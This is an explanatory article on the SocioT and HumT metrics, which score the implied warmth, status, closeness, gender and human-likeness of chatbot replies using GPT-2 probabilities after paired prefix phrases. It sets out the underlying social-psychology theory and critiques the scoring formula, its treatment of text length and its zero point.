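# Measuring implied warmth, status, closeness and gender in language model text with paired prefix phrases

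## What it means to read a speaker from a text

SocioT is a set of four scores for how warm, high in status, close to the listener and feminine the speaker of a text seems. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), of Stanford University, introduced it in *HUMT DUMT* alongside HumT, a score for how human-like a text sounds. The scores come from a language model, a program that predicts which words will follow others. The model gives a text one probability when it follows "The friend said" and another when it follows "The stranger said", and SocioT is calculated from differences of this kind. The researchers intended it mainly for studying chatbot replies, but it can score any English text.

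A text's implied speaker is the kind of person or source it sounds as if it came from, whoever wrote it. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the capital of Malawi. It could reply "The capital of Malawi is Lilongwe" or "Happy to help! I'm pretty sure it's Lilongwe." Cheng and colleagues place these replies at opposite ends of a scale of human-like tone. Both name the same city, and a machine could have written either, but the first sounds like a quiz card and the second sounds like a person who is eager, friendly, perhaps a little junior, and not quite sure of the facts.

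How human a text sounds has little to do with whether a person wrote it. People write both "I love you!" and "2 + 2 = 4", but many would call the first more human. Linguists have long described a similar contrast between immediate, intimate language that is close to speech and distant, abstract language that is close to print. HumT builds on that work, and SocioT draws on social psychology to measure what sort of person the speaker seems to be.

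### Warmth, competence and status

When people meet a stranger, they need to know what the stranger intends towards them and whether the stranger can act on that intention. Cuddy, Fiske and Glick (2008), in *Warmth and Competence as Universal Dimensions of Social Perception*, base their account of social judgement on these two needs. Warmth is the judgement of intent and covers friendliness, kindness, sincerity and trustworthiness. Competence is the judgement of capability and covers skill, intelligence, confidence and efficacy. An experiment that Solomon Asch published in 1946 shows how the two combine. Asch gave participants a list of traits describing a capable man, and they thought him wise if the list also included "warm" but sly if it included "cold" instead.

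Susan Fiske and colleagues made these judgements the dimensions of their stereotype content model in *A model of (often mixed) stereotype content* (2002). According to the model, much of the variation between stereotypes of different groups comes down to how warm and how competent each group is thought to be. American respondents rated the middle class high on both and homeless people low on both. They saw elderly people as warm but not competent, and the rich as competent but not warm. Each combination has its own typical emotion: admiration for the middle class, contempt for homeless people, pity for the elderly and envy for the rich. Many groups are rated high on one dimension and low on the other, so praise on one often comes with disparagement on the other. People who call housewives kind, for instance, also tend to rate them as less capable.

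In the model, status is a social position (prestigious jobs, money, education) from which people very readily infer competence. Cuddy and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.81 between a group's perceived status and its perceived competence in American samples, and 0.77 across samples from 17 nations. In one experiment, researchers assigned students the roles of boss and subordinate by shuffling cards, and the students still rated the "bosses" as more competent after working with them.

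This matters because SocioT has a status score but no competence score. Cheng and colleagues could not separate competence from the topic of the prompt, so they measured status as a stand-in, citing a meta-analysis in which the two correlate at about 0.9. That is a fair reason, but the correlations come from people rating social groups and may not carry over to the voice in a paragraph. A junior technician explaining a fault, for example, can sound competent without having any rank. *Mapping Ethnic Stereotypes and Their Antecedents in Russia* also notes that the link between status and competence is weaker in Russia and other post-communist states.

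Researchers define status in more than one way. *Desperately Seeking Status* defines it as the extent to which others respect and admire a person, and distinguishes it from being liked and accepted. Cheng and colleagues emphasize power more, drawing on research into verbs that put their subject in a strong or weak position. Someone who "demands" has power in the sentence, whether or not anyone admires them. Status in SocioT therefore means perceived social rank or power.

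Some researchers have criticized the two-axis map. Nicolas, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *A Spontaneous Stereotype Content Model*, asked people to describe groups in their own words instead of rating them on ready-made scales. The familiar dimensions came up, but so did health, appearance and deviance, which the older model leaves out. The paper also discusses a rival, the agency-beliefs-communion model, in which socioeconomic status is its own dimension of stereotypes, as is political or religious traditionalism. On that view, a status score does not have to be justified as a substitute for competence.

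Other researchers want to split warmth into sociability and morality (or trust). In *Words of Warmth*, Mohammad (2025) collected ratings of more than 26,000 English words on scales from −3 to 3. "Uplifting" scored 3 for sociability but only 0.67 for trust. A single warmth score combines the two, so a chatbot that opens with "Happy to help!" could score as warm because it sounds sociable, even though the greeting doesn't show whether it is honest.

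### Closeness and gendered language

Social closeness is a property of a relationship, unlike warmth, which is a property of a person. The idea goes back to the sociologist Erving Goffman, who described social distance as the closeness or detachment people perceive between participants in an exchange. Politeness and formality suggest that speaker and listener do not know each other well, while slang and casual phrasing suggest that they do. A stranger giving careful directions can be both warm and distant, and a married couple having an argument are close without much warmth.

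Warmth and closeness often go together in ordinary life, so they are easy to confuse. *The Limits of the Primacy of Morality Hypothesis* explains that psychologists sometimes call warmth the "horizontal" dimension, because it reflects a willingness to move closer to others, and competence the "vertical" dimension, because it reflects a place in a hierarchy. SocioT's warmth and closeness scores are both horizontal, and its status score is vertical.

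In SocioT, gendered language is about what people expect. Since the 1970s, sociolinguists have studied what people expect women to say and how people talk about women, and have argued that these habits help maintain gender hierarchies. A text scores as feminine when it conforms to such expectations, but a man or a machine may have written it, and many women write differently.

Gender also overlaps with the other dimensions in human judgments. Cuddy and colleagues describe a study in which participants rated 300 trait words on several scales. Two factors accounted for almost 90% of the variation. Femininity grouped with morality and concern for others, and masculinity with competence and individual agency. Cheng and colleagues cite older work arguing that stereotypically feminine speech is much the same as powerless speech. So if feminine-sounding text also tends to sound warm and low in status,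 the correlation alone cannot show whether the scores accurately reproduce a stereotype or fail to separate the dimensions.

### How a language model supplies the numbers

A language model of the kind SocioT uses reads from left to right. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. To get the probability of a whole text, one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in the light of everything before it:

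P(text) = P(first token) × P(second token, given the first) × P(third token, given the first two) × …

The probability of any text longer than a few words is tiny, and we can learn little about the speaker from it alone. Long texts are less probable than short ones, and a sentence containing "Lilongwe" is improbable whoever is speaking, because the name is rare.

Comparing two probabilities for the same text removes most of the effect of its length and vocabulary. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives "Good to see you again" a probability of 0.000006 after "The friend said" and 0.000002 after "The stranger said". Only the opening phrase, which SocioT's method calls a prefix phrase, has changed, and the text is three times as likely after the first as after the second.

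The logarithm of that factor is the log-likelihood ratio. This literature uses natural logarithms, so a factor of 3 becomes about 1.1. If the stranger were instead three times as likely to be the speaker, the result would be −1.1, and a text equally likely from either would get 0. The sign shows which speaker is more likely, and the size shows by how much. SocioT applies the same comparison to whole sets of prefix phrases, one set for each end of a dimension.

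The probabilities come from the model's training text. If friends in that text say "good to see you again" more often than strangers do, the model will tend to give the phrase a higher probability after "The friend said" than after "The stranger said". The original scoring model, which supplies the probabilities, was GPT-2, released by OpenAI in 2019. Cheng and colleagues warn that GPT-2 is rooted in American English and its norms. A phrase that sounds pleasantly informal in California may sound presumptuous elsewhere, and GPT-2's probabilities will reflect the Californian usage more closely.

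### Perception by people, by a scoring model and by a chatbot

Researchers use the word "perception" for all of these, which makes them easy to confuse. Someone might type to a chatbot, "hey, quick question, my grandson's maths homework is killing me."

A reader might find the message affectionate and a bit frazzled. That is human perception, and the only way to learn about it is to ask people. GPT-2 assigns the same message one probability after "The friend said" and another after "The stranger said". These probabilities reflect a regularity in written English. They may match what readers perceive, and how closely they do is a question of construct validity, which means whether a score measures the concept it is named after.

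The chatbot that receives the message may infer that the user is a grandparent, guess the user's age or schooling, and adjust its answer to match. SocioT does not measure these impressions of a real user. Researchers usually use it to score the chatbot's reply, and the scoring model can be different from the model that wrote the reply.

### From metaphors to pronouns to speakers

The technique began with *Computational analysis of 140 years of US political speeches*, in which Card, Chang and colleagues (2022) studied 17 million speeches in the US Congress, about 200,000 of them on immigration. They wanted to detect dehumanising metaphors even where speakers used no openly dehumanising words. Stanford HAI's *How have attitudes towards US immigration changed* gives an example from 1893, when a speaker asked, "shall this swarm of aliens be turned back?" The word "swarm" likens immigrants to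 insects without directly calling them insects.

They replaced each mention of immigrants with a blank, for example by removing "foreigners" from "the tendency of foreigners to flock together". BERT, a masked language model trained to fill in missing words from the words on both sides, then assigned a probability to each word that might fill the blank. They added up the probabilities for words from categories such as animals, cargo, disease and vermin. To compare parties, they took the logarithm of the average for Republican mentions of immigrants divided by the average for Democratic ones. Over the past two decades, the Republican average was significantly higher.

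As a check, three of the study's authors judged whether an animal word would plausibly fill the blank in a sample of sentences. They agreed reasonably well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and their judgements correlated at 0.73 with the log probabilities from BERT. This is good evidence that the model and careful readers fill blanks alike. The check did not test whether an audience hearing the speech would think of animals.

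Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *ANTHROSCORE*, studied things described as people, the reverse of people described as things. They blanked out mentions of technical objects such as "the model" or "the algorithm" in scientific abstracts and news headlines. They then used RoBERTa, a masked language model, to estimate the probability of a human pronoun ("he", "she") filling the gap and the probability of a non-human one ("it"). AnthroScore is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) reused the score in *From tools to thieves* and give a simple example: for "AI is a teacher", compare "He is a teacher" with "It is a teacher". The first sentence is much more probable, so the metaphor scores above zero.

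A score of 1 means that the human reading is about 2.7 times likelier than the non-human one. Most technical prose scores far lower. The average in a random sample of sentences was −3.28, which makes "it" roughly 27 times likelier than a human pronoun. Two authors labelled 400 sentences for anthropomorphism without seeing the scores, and reached strong agreement after two rounds (Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement). Sentences they labelled anthropomorphic were significantly more likely to score above the average. Across the full collection, news headlines scored higher than research abstracts, and the abstracts' scores rose gradually over about 15 years.

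Both of these methods need something in the sentence to blank out, and both measure how a writer portrays that thing. SocioT and HumT don't need a blank. Given "The AI is my best friend", AnthroScore measures how human the AI seems, while HumT measures how human the speaker seems. SocioT and HumT can therefore score "Happy to help!", which mentions no entity that a program could usefully mask. The disadvantage is that a phrase like "The friend said" sits outside the text, so its effect is mixed with everything else that makes the text likely or unlikely, whereas a blank in the middle of a sentence has context on both sides that narrows what can fill it.

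### Why an implied speaker might do harm

The first worry is over-reliance. Readers may check a friend's advice less carefully than a leaflet's, so they may trust a system that sounds like a friend more than they should. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a reply about the dosage of Levaquin, an antibiotic, that begins "Oh, hey!" A related worry is that users may come to depend emotionally on the closeness in a chatbot's language when, as Cheng and colleagues argue, the system has no feelings behind it.

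There is some evidence that the impression matters. In the study of metaphors, Cheng and colleagues asked a representative sample of Americans what AI is like and analysed nearly 12,000 answers given between May 2023 and August 2024. Warmth in those metaphors rose by 41% and human-likeness by 34%, and both were among the better predictors of people's trust in AI and willingness to use it. But these were correlations, and they concerned AI in general, not the wording of particular replies. Trust is also not always a mistake, and the AnthroScore paper lists benefits of describing technology in human-like terms, including making it easier to understand for people with little technical background.

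The concern about stereotypes is different because it applies even to users who know the assistant is software and double-check every answer. Many digital assistants have had feminine names and subservient roles. If their language also sounds feminine and low in status, it repeats an old stereotype, the pleasant woman who is there to help, in a very large number of conversations.

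## How prefix phrases become a score

The comparison of "The friend said" with "The stranger said" used one phrase for each end of a scale. SocioT mostly uses several, and Cheng and colleagues combine them in one formula. For a text s and a dimension D, such as warmth, the score is

T_D(s) = log [ P_D+(s) / P_D−(s) ]

where D+ is the positive set of phrases and D− is the negative set. A score above zero means that the positive set came out ahead. Both quantities inside the brackets follow the same recipe, which for the positive set is

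P_D+(s) = (1/100) × Σ (over 100 runs) Σ (over phrases w in D+) P(w + first 300 characters of s)

A program puts a phrase in front of the first 300 characters of the text, and GPT-2 computes the probability of the whole string. The program does this for every phrase in the set and adds up the probabilities. It then repeats the process 100 times and takes the average. HumT uses the same formula, with "He said" and "She said" in the positive set and "It said" in the negative set.

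In the paper's example, GPT-2 gives probabilities for "He said Hello!", "She said Hello!" and "It said Hello!" The program adds the first two, divides by the third and takes the logarithm. The score is above zero because people say hello far more often than things do in GPT-2's training text, while a string of computer code scores below zero.

The formula leaves out some details needed to reproduce the scores, including punctuation. The "Hello!" example has no quotation marks, but in the lecture *Measuring and controlling anthropomorphism*, Cheng puts them around the text that follows "She said". An opening quotation mark is a strong sign that speech comes next, so it probably changes the probabilities.

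Another is the size of the scoring model. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts during training). The smallest is about the same size as the version of RoBERTa that Cheng and colleagues used for AnthroScore, which has 125 million parameters. Their description of GPT-2 as much larger than the masked models in earlier work of this kind therefore doesn't fit the smallest GPT-2.

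### The phrase has a probability of its own

P(w + s) is the probability of the whole string, including the phrase. It splits into two factors:

P(phrase + text) = P(phrase) × P(text, given the phrase)

This is the same rule that builds up the probability of a text token by token, applied at the point where the phrase ends and the text begins. When each set has only one phrase, as in the gender score, taking logarithms turns the formula into a sum:

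T = [log P(phrase+) − log P(phrase−)] + [log P(text, given phrase+) − log P(text, given phrase−)]

The second bracket is the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the text fits one phrase than the other. The first bracket depends only on how much more probable one phrase is than the other under GPT-2, so it is the same for every text.

When a set has several phrases, adding their probabilities gives the common ones more influence. The positive set for warmth includes both "The friend said" and "The idol said". Suppose GPT-2 finds the first phrase 20 times as probable as the second. If a text fits an idol seven times better than a friend, "The friend said" would still contribute almost three times as much to the total as "The idol said".

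There is a reasonable argument for counting the phrase's own probability. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of the two whole-string probabilities equals the odds that one phrase rather than the other came before the text. Cheng and colleagues describe HumT as the model's estimate of how likely a text is to come from a specific individual, and these odds fit that description. For example, if newspapers quote men more often than women, someone who finds an unattributed newspaper quotation should start by assuming that the speaker is more likely to be a man.

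These starting odds come from GPT-2's training text, which is mostly web pages. How often a web page contains "He said" is not evidence of who a chatbot's reply sounds like. Cheng and colleagues also describe the method as assessing how much more likely a text is to follow one kind of subject than another, and the second bracket is enough to measure that.

### A worked example

Here is the gender score for an eight-token text, with invented numbers. Each phrase has two tokens, so the whole string has ten.

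| Log probability | "She said" | "He said" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase alone | −9.0 | −8.2 | −0.8 |
| Text, given the phrase | −22.4 | −23.6 | +1.2 |
| Phrase and text together | −31.4 | −31.8 | +0.4 |
| Phrase and text, averaged over 10 tokens | −3.14 | −3.18 | +0.04 |

The log-likelihood ratio is +1.2, so the text is about 3.3 times as likely after "She said" as after "He said" (e^1.2 ≈ 3.3). The published formula gives +0.4 because "She said" is the rarer phrase in this example, which lowers the score by 0.8. Dividing by the number of tokens reduces the score to +0.04.

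Suppose a second text of the same length has a smaller log-likelihood ratio, +0.5, so it is still about 1.6 times as likely after "She said". The phrases contribute −0.8 as before, so the published formula gives −0.3, or −0.03 when averaged over ten tokens. The text is therefore scored as masculine even though it fits "She said" better.

### The reported scores are too small for the formula

The published formula doesn't divide by the number of tokens. The table includes the last row because the scores Cheng and colleagues report look like that row, not the one above it.

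The reported mean scores are lower than the sizes of the phrase sets would suggest. HumT adds up two phrases on one side and has one on the other. If all three phrases were equally common and fitted a text equally well, the ratio would be 2 and the score would be log 2, or about 0.69. The closeness score has six phrases against one, so under the same assumptions it would be log 6, or about 1.79. But in the paper's charts of chatbot replies, the mean HumT scores lie between about 0 and 0.14, and the mean closeness scores are within a few tenths of zero.

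Differences in how common the phrases are could cancel these head starts only if they offset them almost exactly for both scores. For HumT, that would require "It said" to be more probable than "He said" and "She said", which is the opposite of what one would expect.

The axis range in one of the paper's charts is harder to explain away. The chart plots the logarithm of HumT's numerator against the logarithm of its denominator for many texts, and both axes run from −10 to 0. The log probability of a 300-character string should be far lower. *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026), a study of rewriting AI text in a human style, reports that GPT-2 has a perplexity of 23.69 on its human-written reference texts. Perplexity is e raised to the average negative log probability per token, so the average log probability is about −3.2 per token. Three hundred characters of English make roughly 70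 tokens, so the whole string would have a log probability near −220. That is far outside the chart's range, but an average of −3.2 per token would fall well inside it.

The formula as printed is also difficult to compute directly. A log probability of −220 corresponds to a probability of about 10^−96, which rounds to zero in the single-precision numbers that programs usually use to run GPT-2. A program that followed the formula literally would then divide zero by zero, so it would need to use higher precision or work with logarithms throughout.

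The likeliest explanation is that the program divides each log probability by the number of tokens. That alone would not be enough, because adding two averaged probabilities against one would still give HumT its head start of 0.69. The program probably also takes the average over the phrases in a set instead of their sum. In that case the working formula is close to this:

T_D(s) ≈ (mean of log P(w + s) / number of tokens, over D+) − (mean of the same quantity, over D−)

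This is an inference from the published numbers, and it could be checked against the code that Cheng and colleagues released on GitHub, in a repository called humtdumt. They could easily have averaged per token without mentioning it, since Hugging Face's Transformers, the software library behind AnthroScore, returns that average by default when a program uses GPT-2 to score a text.

Averaging would also explain why HumT and AnthroScore have different scales. Cheng gives examples of sentences with AnthroScores of 1.9 and −5.5, while the paper's plots of HumT for individual texts run from about −0.2 to 0.3. AnthroScore compares words that might fill a single blank, while HumT compares strings of up to about 70 tokens. If HumT added up the evidence from every token, its scores should vary more than AnthroScore's.

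### Text length

Researchers often divide a sentence's score by its number of tokens when they compare different sentences. *CxMP* (2026), a test of how well language models understand grammatical constructions, does this to reduce bias from sentence length.

SocioT doesn't have that problem, because the same text appears on both sides of the comparison. But its score still depends on length, because a long text contains more evidence about its speaker than a short one. Suppose every token of a text favours "She said" by 0.15, which is the average for the eight-token text in the table. A 70-token text in the same style would have a log-likelihood ratio of +10.5, and the published formula would give it a score of +9.7, more than 20 times the short text's +0.4.

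Averaging keeps the two much closer together, at +0.13 and +0.04. It measures how dense the cues are in the text, which is probably closer to what people mean by tone. The drawback is that a single strong cue counts for less as the text around it grows. If the eight tokens in the table were a greeting followed by 62 tokens of neutral information, the total would stay at +0.4 but the average would fall from +0.04 to about +0.006. But a reader might well form an impression of the speaker from the greeting and keep it for the rest of the reply.

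This makes one of the paper's findings harder to interpret. Cheng and colleagues compared the texts with the highest and lowest HumT scores, and high word count was among the features most strongly associated with low scores. Long replies may really sound less human, because they tend to be explanations and lists. But typical HumT scores are above zero, so diluting the cues in a longer text would also lower the score.

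Cutting each text at 300 characters limits the effect of length on the score. Every reply longer than that contributes about the same number of tokens, so the scores of a 400-word essay and a 100-word answer are comparable. Cheng and colleagues say they cut the texts to avoid problems with tokenization, and that 300 characters are enough to assess the implied speaker. GPT-2 accepts up to 1,024 tokens at once, so its input limit did not require cutting the texts this short.

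SocioT scores only the first 300 characters of a reply, about 50 words, which is just the opening of a typical chatbot reply. That includes "Happy to help!" but usually leaves out "Let me know if you have any other questions!" and any change of manner halfway through. A reply that begins with a dry definition and ends with three sentences of sympathy would score as dry. The opening may shape a reader's impression more than any other part, but that is an assumption about readers built into the formula.

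The length of the phrases also matters if the program averages over tokens. GPT-2 splits some less common words into pieces, and the later pieces are often easy to predict from the first. An extra token with a log probability near zero raises the average. In the table, if "He said" took three tokens instead of two with the same total, its average would be −31.8 / 11 = −2.89, and the score would go from +0.04 to −0.25. For a 70-token text, the shift would be only about 0.04. Whether this affects SocioT depends on how GPT-2 splits words such as "examiner" and "proclaimed".

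### Where zero lies

In AnthroScore, a score of zero means that the masked model assigns equal probability to human and non-human pronouns in the blank. A zero in SocioT does not necessarily mean that a text sounds neither warm nor cold, or neither masculine nor feminine.

A pure log-likelihood ratio would justify a version of that reading, since zero would mean that the text fits both phrases equally well. But in the published formula, zero means that the fit of the text exactly offsets the difference between the phrases. With the invented figures above, a text has to fit "She said" better by 0.8 before its gender score reaches zero.

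Cheng and colleagues list "The Korean War broke out on June 25, 1950." among their low-scoring examples for gender. Its negative score counts as masculine. GPT-2's training text may contain more men than women stating facts about wars, or the sentence may be neutral and score below zero because "He said" is the more common phrase. We can't tell from the score alone which explanation is right.

If the program averages over tokens, the phrases' contribution depends on the text's length. The difference of −0.8 becomes about −0.01 when the whole string has 72 tokens, which is small even for a SocioT score. When the text has only two tokens, as "Hello!" probably does, the difference becomes −0.2. The scores of very short texts therefore depend substantially on the phrases, and a researcher who compares one-line greetings with full paragraphs will partly be comparing their lengths.

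The default scoring in the Transformers library could change this again, because it leaves out the first token, which has no earlier token to predict it from. For the gender score, that would remove the probabilities of "He" and "She" and leave only the probabilities of "said" after each, which are likely to be similar. It would not help the status score, whose phrases all begin with "He" and differ in the verb. "He asked" is surely more common than "He proclaimed", and that difference would still affect the score.

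Other researchers have assumed that a score of zero is neutral. In *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, Ayad and Mitra (2026) had GPT-4.1 Mini generate 690 prompts, modelled on Reddit posts, in which someone describes an everyday quarrel and asks a chatbot who was in the wrong. They scored four models' replies for human-like tone, warmth and closeness. All the average scores were positive, which they took to mean that all four models have a "human-leaning" style.

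That conclusion needs a zero point that separates human-leaning from machine-leaning text, and the formula doesn't provide one. The comparison between models is better supported. GPT-4.1 Mini had the highest average on all three scores and Gemini 2.5 Flash the lowest. If most replies are longer than 300 characters, the phrases add nearly the same amount to every score, and that amount cancels when one model's average is subtracted from another's.

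Cheng and colleagues tested the signs of the scores and found that human annotators gave texts with positive scores the matching label more often than chance would predict. But a test like this can get that result even if zero isn't the best dividing line. For example, if people only began to judge texts as human-like at a HumT score of 0.05, texts with positive scores would still be labeled human-like more often than texts with negative scores.

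Researchers who want a zero they can interpret could add up the log probabilities of only the text's tokens, leaving out those of the prefix phrase. This takes little extra work because GPT-2 already produces a probability for each token. They could also score a sample of texts that readers have judged neutral and subtract the sample's average from every score.

### What "4% less human-like" means

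The small scores also affect how to read the gap between two groups of texts. PRISM is a collection of chatbot conversations in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries gave their preferences between replies. The mean HumT there is about 0.04 for the replies that people preferred and 0.08 for the ones they liked less. (The sentence in which Cheng and colleagues report these figures has them the wrong way round, but their chart and their conclusion make the order clear.)

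To interpret the gap, the paper undoes the logarithms. A score of 0.08 becomes e^0.08 ≈ 1.08, which the paper treats as 1.08 times more likely to seem human-like, and a score of 0.04 becomes 1.04. The difference is about 4% of 1.04, so the paper describes the preferred replies as 4% less human-like. Its charts label the bars with similar percentages.

If the scores are totals, the arithmetic is right, and the odds in favour of the human phrases differ by about 4%. If they are averages per token, the 4% applies to each token and compounds. Over 72 tokens, a gap of 0.04 per token adds up to about 2.9, so the odds for the whole string would differ by a factor of about 18 (e^2.9). The worked example shows the same effect on a smaller scale: a text with a score of +0.04 was 3.3 times as likely after one phrase as after the other.

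Both figures describe GPT-2's odds between two ways of introducing a text, and nobody has shown that readers' impressions of how human a reply seems rise in step with those odds. A reply could be 18 times as likely after "She said" as after "It said" and still strike most readers as only slightly more personal than the reply it is compared with. Finding out would take a different measurement, such as the share of readers who call a reply human-like at each level of the score. Until then, a gap in SocioT or HumT is best reported in the score's own units. In those units, the gap in PRISM is less than a tenth of the range of the paper's plots of individual texts, which run from about −0.2 to 0.3.

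### The hundred runs

Cheng and colleagues average over 100 runs "to account for noise in the computing of output probabilities". This is puzzling, because a trained model with fixed parameters normally gives the same probability for the same string every time. Randomness usually enters when a program generates text by drawing each new token from the model's probabilities, but SocioT doesn't generate text with GPT-2.

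Some variation can come from the hardware. A graphics processor may add numbers in a different order on different runs, which slightly changes the rounding error. These differences are normally far too small to matter for scores reported to two decimal places.

Dropout is a better candidate. This training technique switches off a random selection of a network's internal units at each step, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Programs normally turn it off after training, and the Transformers library does this automatically when it loads a model. If a program turned it back on, GPT-2 would give a slightly different probability on every run, and averaging 100 runs would cut the typical random error to about a tenth of a single run's.

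If dropout was on, the published scores come from GPT-2 with parts of it randomly switched off, and anyone who repeats the work with the ordinary model will get somewhat different numbers. If dropout was off, all 100 runs gave the same result, and a single run would produce the same score in a hundredth of the computing time.

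## How the phrases are chosen and matched

The scores depend heavily on which phrases go into the two sets. Cheng and colleagues use these:

| Score | Positive set | Negative set |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | "She said" | "He said" |
| HumT | "He said" and "She said" | "It said" |
| Status | "He ...", with commanded, proclaimed or demanded | "He ...", with pleaded, mentioned or asked |
| Warmth | "The ... said", with friend, lover, mentor or idol | "The ... said", with stranger, enemy, examiner or dictator |
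| Closeness | "My ... said", with husband, wife, boyfriend, girlfriend, partner or friend | "The stranger said" |

The phrases were meant to use words that occur often enough to be useful. Each phrase was also meant to have a partner in the other set that matches it in topic and genre and differs only in the dimension being measured. Two pairs are named explicitly, "idol" with "dictator" and "demand" with "ask". The order of the words suggests the other pairs, such as "mentor" with "examiner" and "commanded" with "pleaded". Closeness is an exception, because all six of its positive phrases share one opposite.

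Phrases are matched to cancel out the topic. A text about public life should become more likely after both "The idol said" and "The dictator said". If both probabilities rise by the same factor, the comparison between them stays the same. This only works if the program combines the phrases correctly.

Suppose a warmth score uses two pairs, "friend"/"stranger" and "idol"/"dictator", with invented relative probabilities. For a text about gardening, "friend" gets 20, "stranger" 10, "idol" 1 and "dictator" 2. For a text about public life, "idol" and "dictator" are each ten times likelier, at 10 and 20, and the other two are unchanged. The published formula adds up each set before dividing, so the gardening text scores log(21/12) ≈ 0.56 and the public-life text scores log(30/30) = 0. The second text looks colder only because of its topic. If the program averages logarithms instead, as the size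 of the published scores suggests, both texts score 0. With sets of equal size, subtracting the average logarithm of one set from that of the other gives the same result as averaging the log ratios of the pairs, so any factor that multiplies both probabilities in a pair cancels.

### Finding the speakers

Some of the speakers in the table came from chatbot replies. Cheng and colleagues put a blank in front of each reply, as in "___ said The capital of Malawi is Lilongwe", and had BERT fill it. They kept the 15 most likely words for each reply, then took the 200 most common across all replies. They grouped these 200 words with K-means clustering, which sorts items into a chosen number of groups by similarity.

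Many of the words were occupations, which reflected what the user had asked about, probably because BERT uses the whole reply to fill the blank. Whatever its tone, a reply about antibiotics suggests a doctor, and one about a lease suggests a lawyer. A pair such as "The judge said" and "The waiter said", if used to measure status, would mostly separate legal text from text about food. Cheng and colleagues therefore dropped the occupations and kept more general words.

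The closeness phrases name speakers at different distances from the listener. For warmth, the warm speakers were chosen first, and each was then matched with a cold one. The warm end of the scale therefore describes speakers that chatbots often sound like, but the cold end may not. Cheng and colleagues point out that companies design chatbots to be friendly and that chatbots rarely produce cold or antisocial language.

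The procedure narrows the choice of phrases but leaves much to judgement. BERT fills the blank with a single token, so it can produce "friend" but not "my oldest friend". The paper doesn't print the 200 words or the clusters, so readers can't see which candidates were rejected in favour of "mentor" and "idol".

### The markers that didn't work

Cheng and colleagues found that more obvious measures of human-likeness, such as comparing "The human said" with "The robot said", gave scores that followed the connotations of the particular words too closely. They tried "human", "robot", "machine", "AI", "book" and "the wise one", as well as various occupations. Each of the six quoted terms had a correlation of about −0.08 with HumT, which was statistically significant but accounts for less than 1% of the variation.

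Robots in GPT-2's training text probably speak mostly in science fiction, where their lines may be menacing or comic. Using "AI" creates a different problem. A reply that begins "As an AI, I don't have feelings" will probably be more likely after "The AI said" simply because "AI" has just appeared.

These correlations are weaker evidence against the markers than they look. "Human" and "robot" should have correlations with opposite signs, but both are negative and about the same size. The paper doesn't explain what each marker was compared with. If the researchers used the probability of a text after one phrase without dividing it by a baseline, length and vocabulary would outweigh any effect of the speaker, and all the markers would give similar results.

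The comparison also used HumT as the reference measure. A low correlation means that a marker measures something different from HumT. Both would have to be compared with readers' judgements to find out which is closer to what readers mean by "human-like".

### Why there is a status score and no competence score

Cheng and colleagues had trouble separating competence from topic, possibly because of the concept itself. People are competent at something, so the natural phrases for a competent speaker ("The surgeon said", "The engineer said") also suggest a topic. General phrases such as "The expert said" have a similar problem, because experts in news articles talk mostly about what journalists ask them.

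Rank is easier to express without naming a field. The 0.9 correlation used to justify the substitution comes from *Poor but Warm, Rich but Cold (and Competent)* by Durante, Tablante and Fiske (2017). In *Stereotypes of Social Groups in Mainland China*, a study of Chinese undergraduates, the correlation was 0.81 across 43 social groups. Averaging over many respondents removes much of the disagreement between individuals, so the correlation in any one person's judgements is probably weaker.

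A bigger problem is that status changes other impressions. Durante and colleagues found that people in many countries stereotype the rich as competent but cold, and the poor as less competent but warmer. In *The effects of social vs. personal power on universal dimensions*, respondents rated rich people 0.65 points higher than poor people on competence, on a scale with a midpoint of about 4. They also rated rich people 1.17 points higher on agency, which is closer to assertiveness, and 0.91 points lower on warmth.

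In that study, moving from poor to rich changed perceived warmth more than perceived competence. If the same holds for voices in text, a high status score indicates an assertive, cold speaker at least as well as it indicates a capable one.

### Verbs that put someone in charge

The status phrases come from a list of verbs that Sap, Prasetio and colleagues (2017) built for *Connotation Frames of Power and Agency in Modern Films* to study how scripts portray men and women. The list is meant to capture what a verb implies about the people on either side of it. "He implored the tribunal to show mercy" implies that he has lower status than the tribunal, while "He demanded the tribunal show mercy" implies that he has higher status.

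The researchers hired crowdworkers to label 1,700 verbs that take an object. Each verb appeared between placeholders, as in "X rescues Y", so that names would not influence the answer. Workers chose whether X had more authority, Y had more, or the two had similar authority. The instructions gave "X vetoes Y" as an example of X having more authority and "X idolizes Y" as an example of Y having more.

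Three workers labelled each verb. Pairs of workers gave the same answer only 56% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha was low, at 0.34. But they rarely gave opposite answers, and agreement rises to 96% if "similar" counts as agreeing with either of the other answers. The list is therefore fairly reliable for verbs at the extremes, such as "commanded" and "pleaded", and less reliable for milder ones.

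About 73% of the verbs gave more power to the subject, and only 13.5%, or about 230 verbs, gave more to the object. Most verbs can't introduce a quotation, so there are few options for the low-status phrase in a pair. This may explain why "mentioned" is used.

SocioT also uses the verbs in a different grammatical setting from the one the crowdworkers judged. They judged a relationship between X and Y, but when "He mentioned" is followed by a chatbot's reply, there is no Y. The low authority of someone who "mentions" another person may have little to do with the authority of someone who mentions a fact. This is less of a problem for "pleaded", because pleading implies a listener with the power to refuse.

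### What else differs within the pairs

Cheng and colleagues intend the phrases in each pair to differ only in the dimension they measure. This is very hard to do with ordinary words, and a reader can find other differences between the phrases. Determining whether those differences affect the scores requires scored texts.

Cheng and colleagues used LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a program that counts how often a text uses words from categories such as pronouns or religion. For each score, they compared the highest-scoring quarter of texts with the lowest-scoring quarter. The next table combines the five features that differed most in chatbot replies with the five that differed most in web text.

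| Score | Features of low-scoring texts | Features of high-scoring texts |
|---|---|---|
| HumT | Analytic style, numbers, other punctuation, long words, long sentences, more words | "I" and other pronouns, verbs, auxiliary verbs, function words, warm words |
| Closeness | Analytic style, articles, commas, long words, long sentences, more words | "I", "you" and other pronouns, social words, warm words, "allure" |
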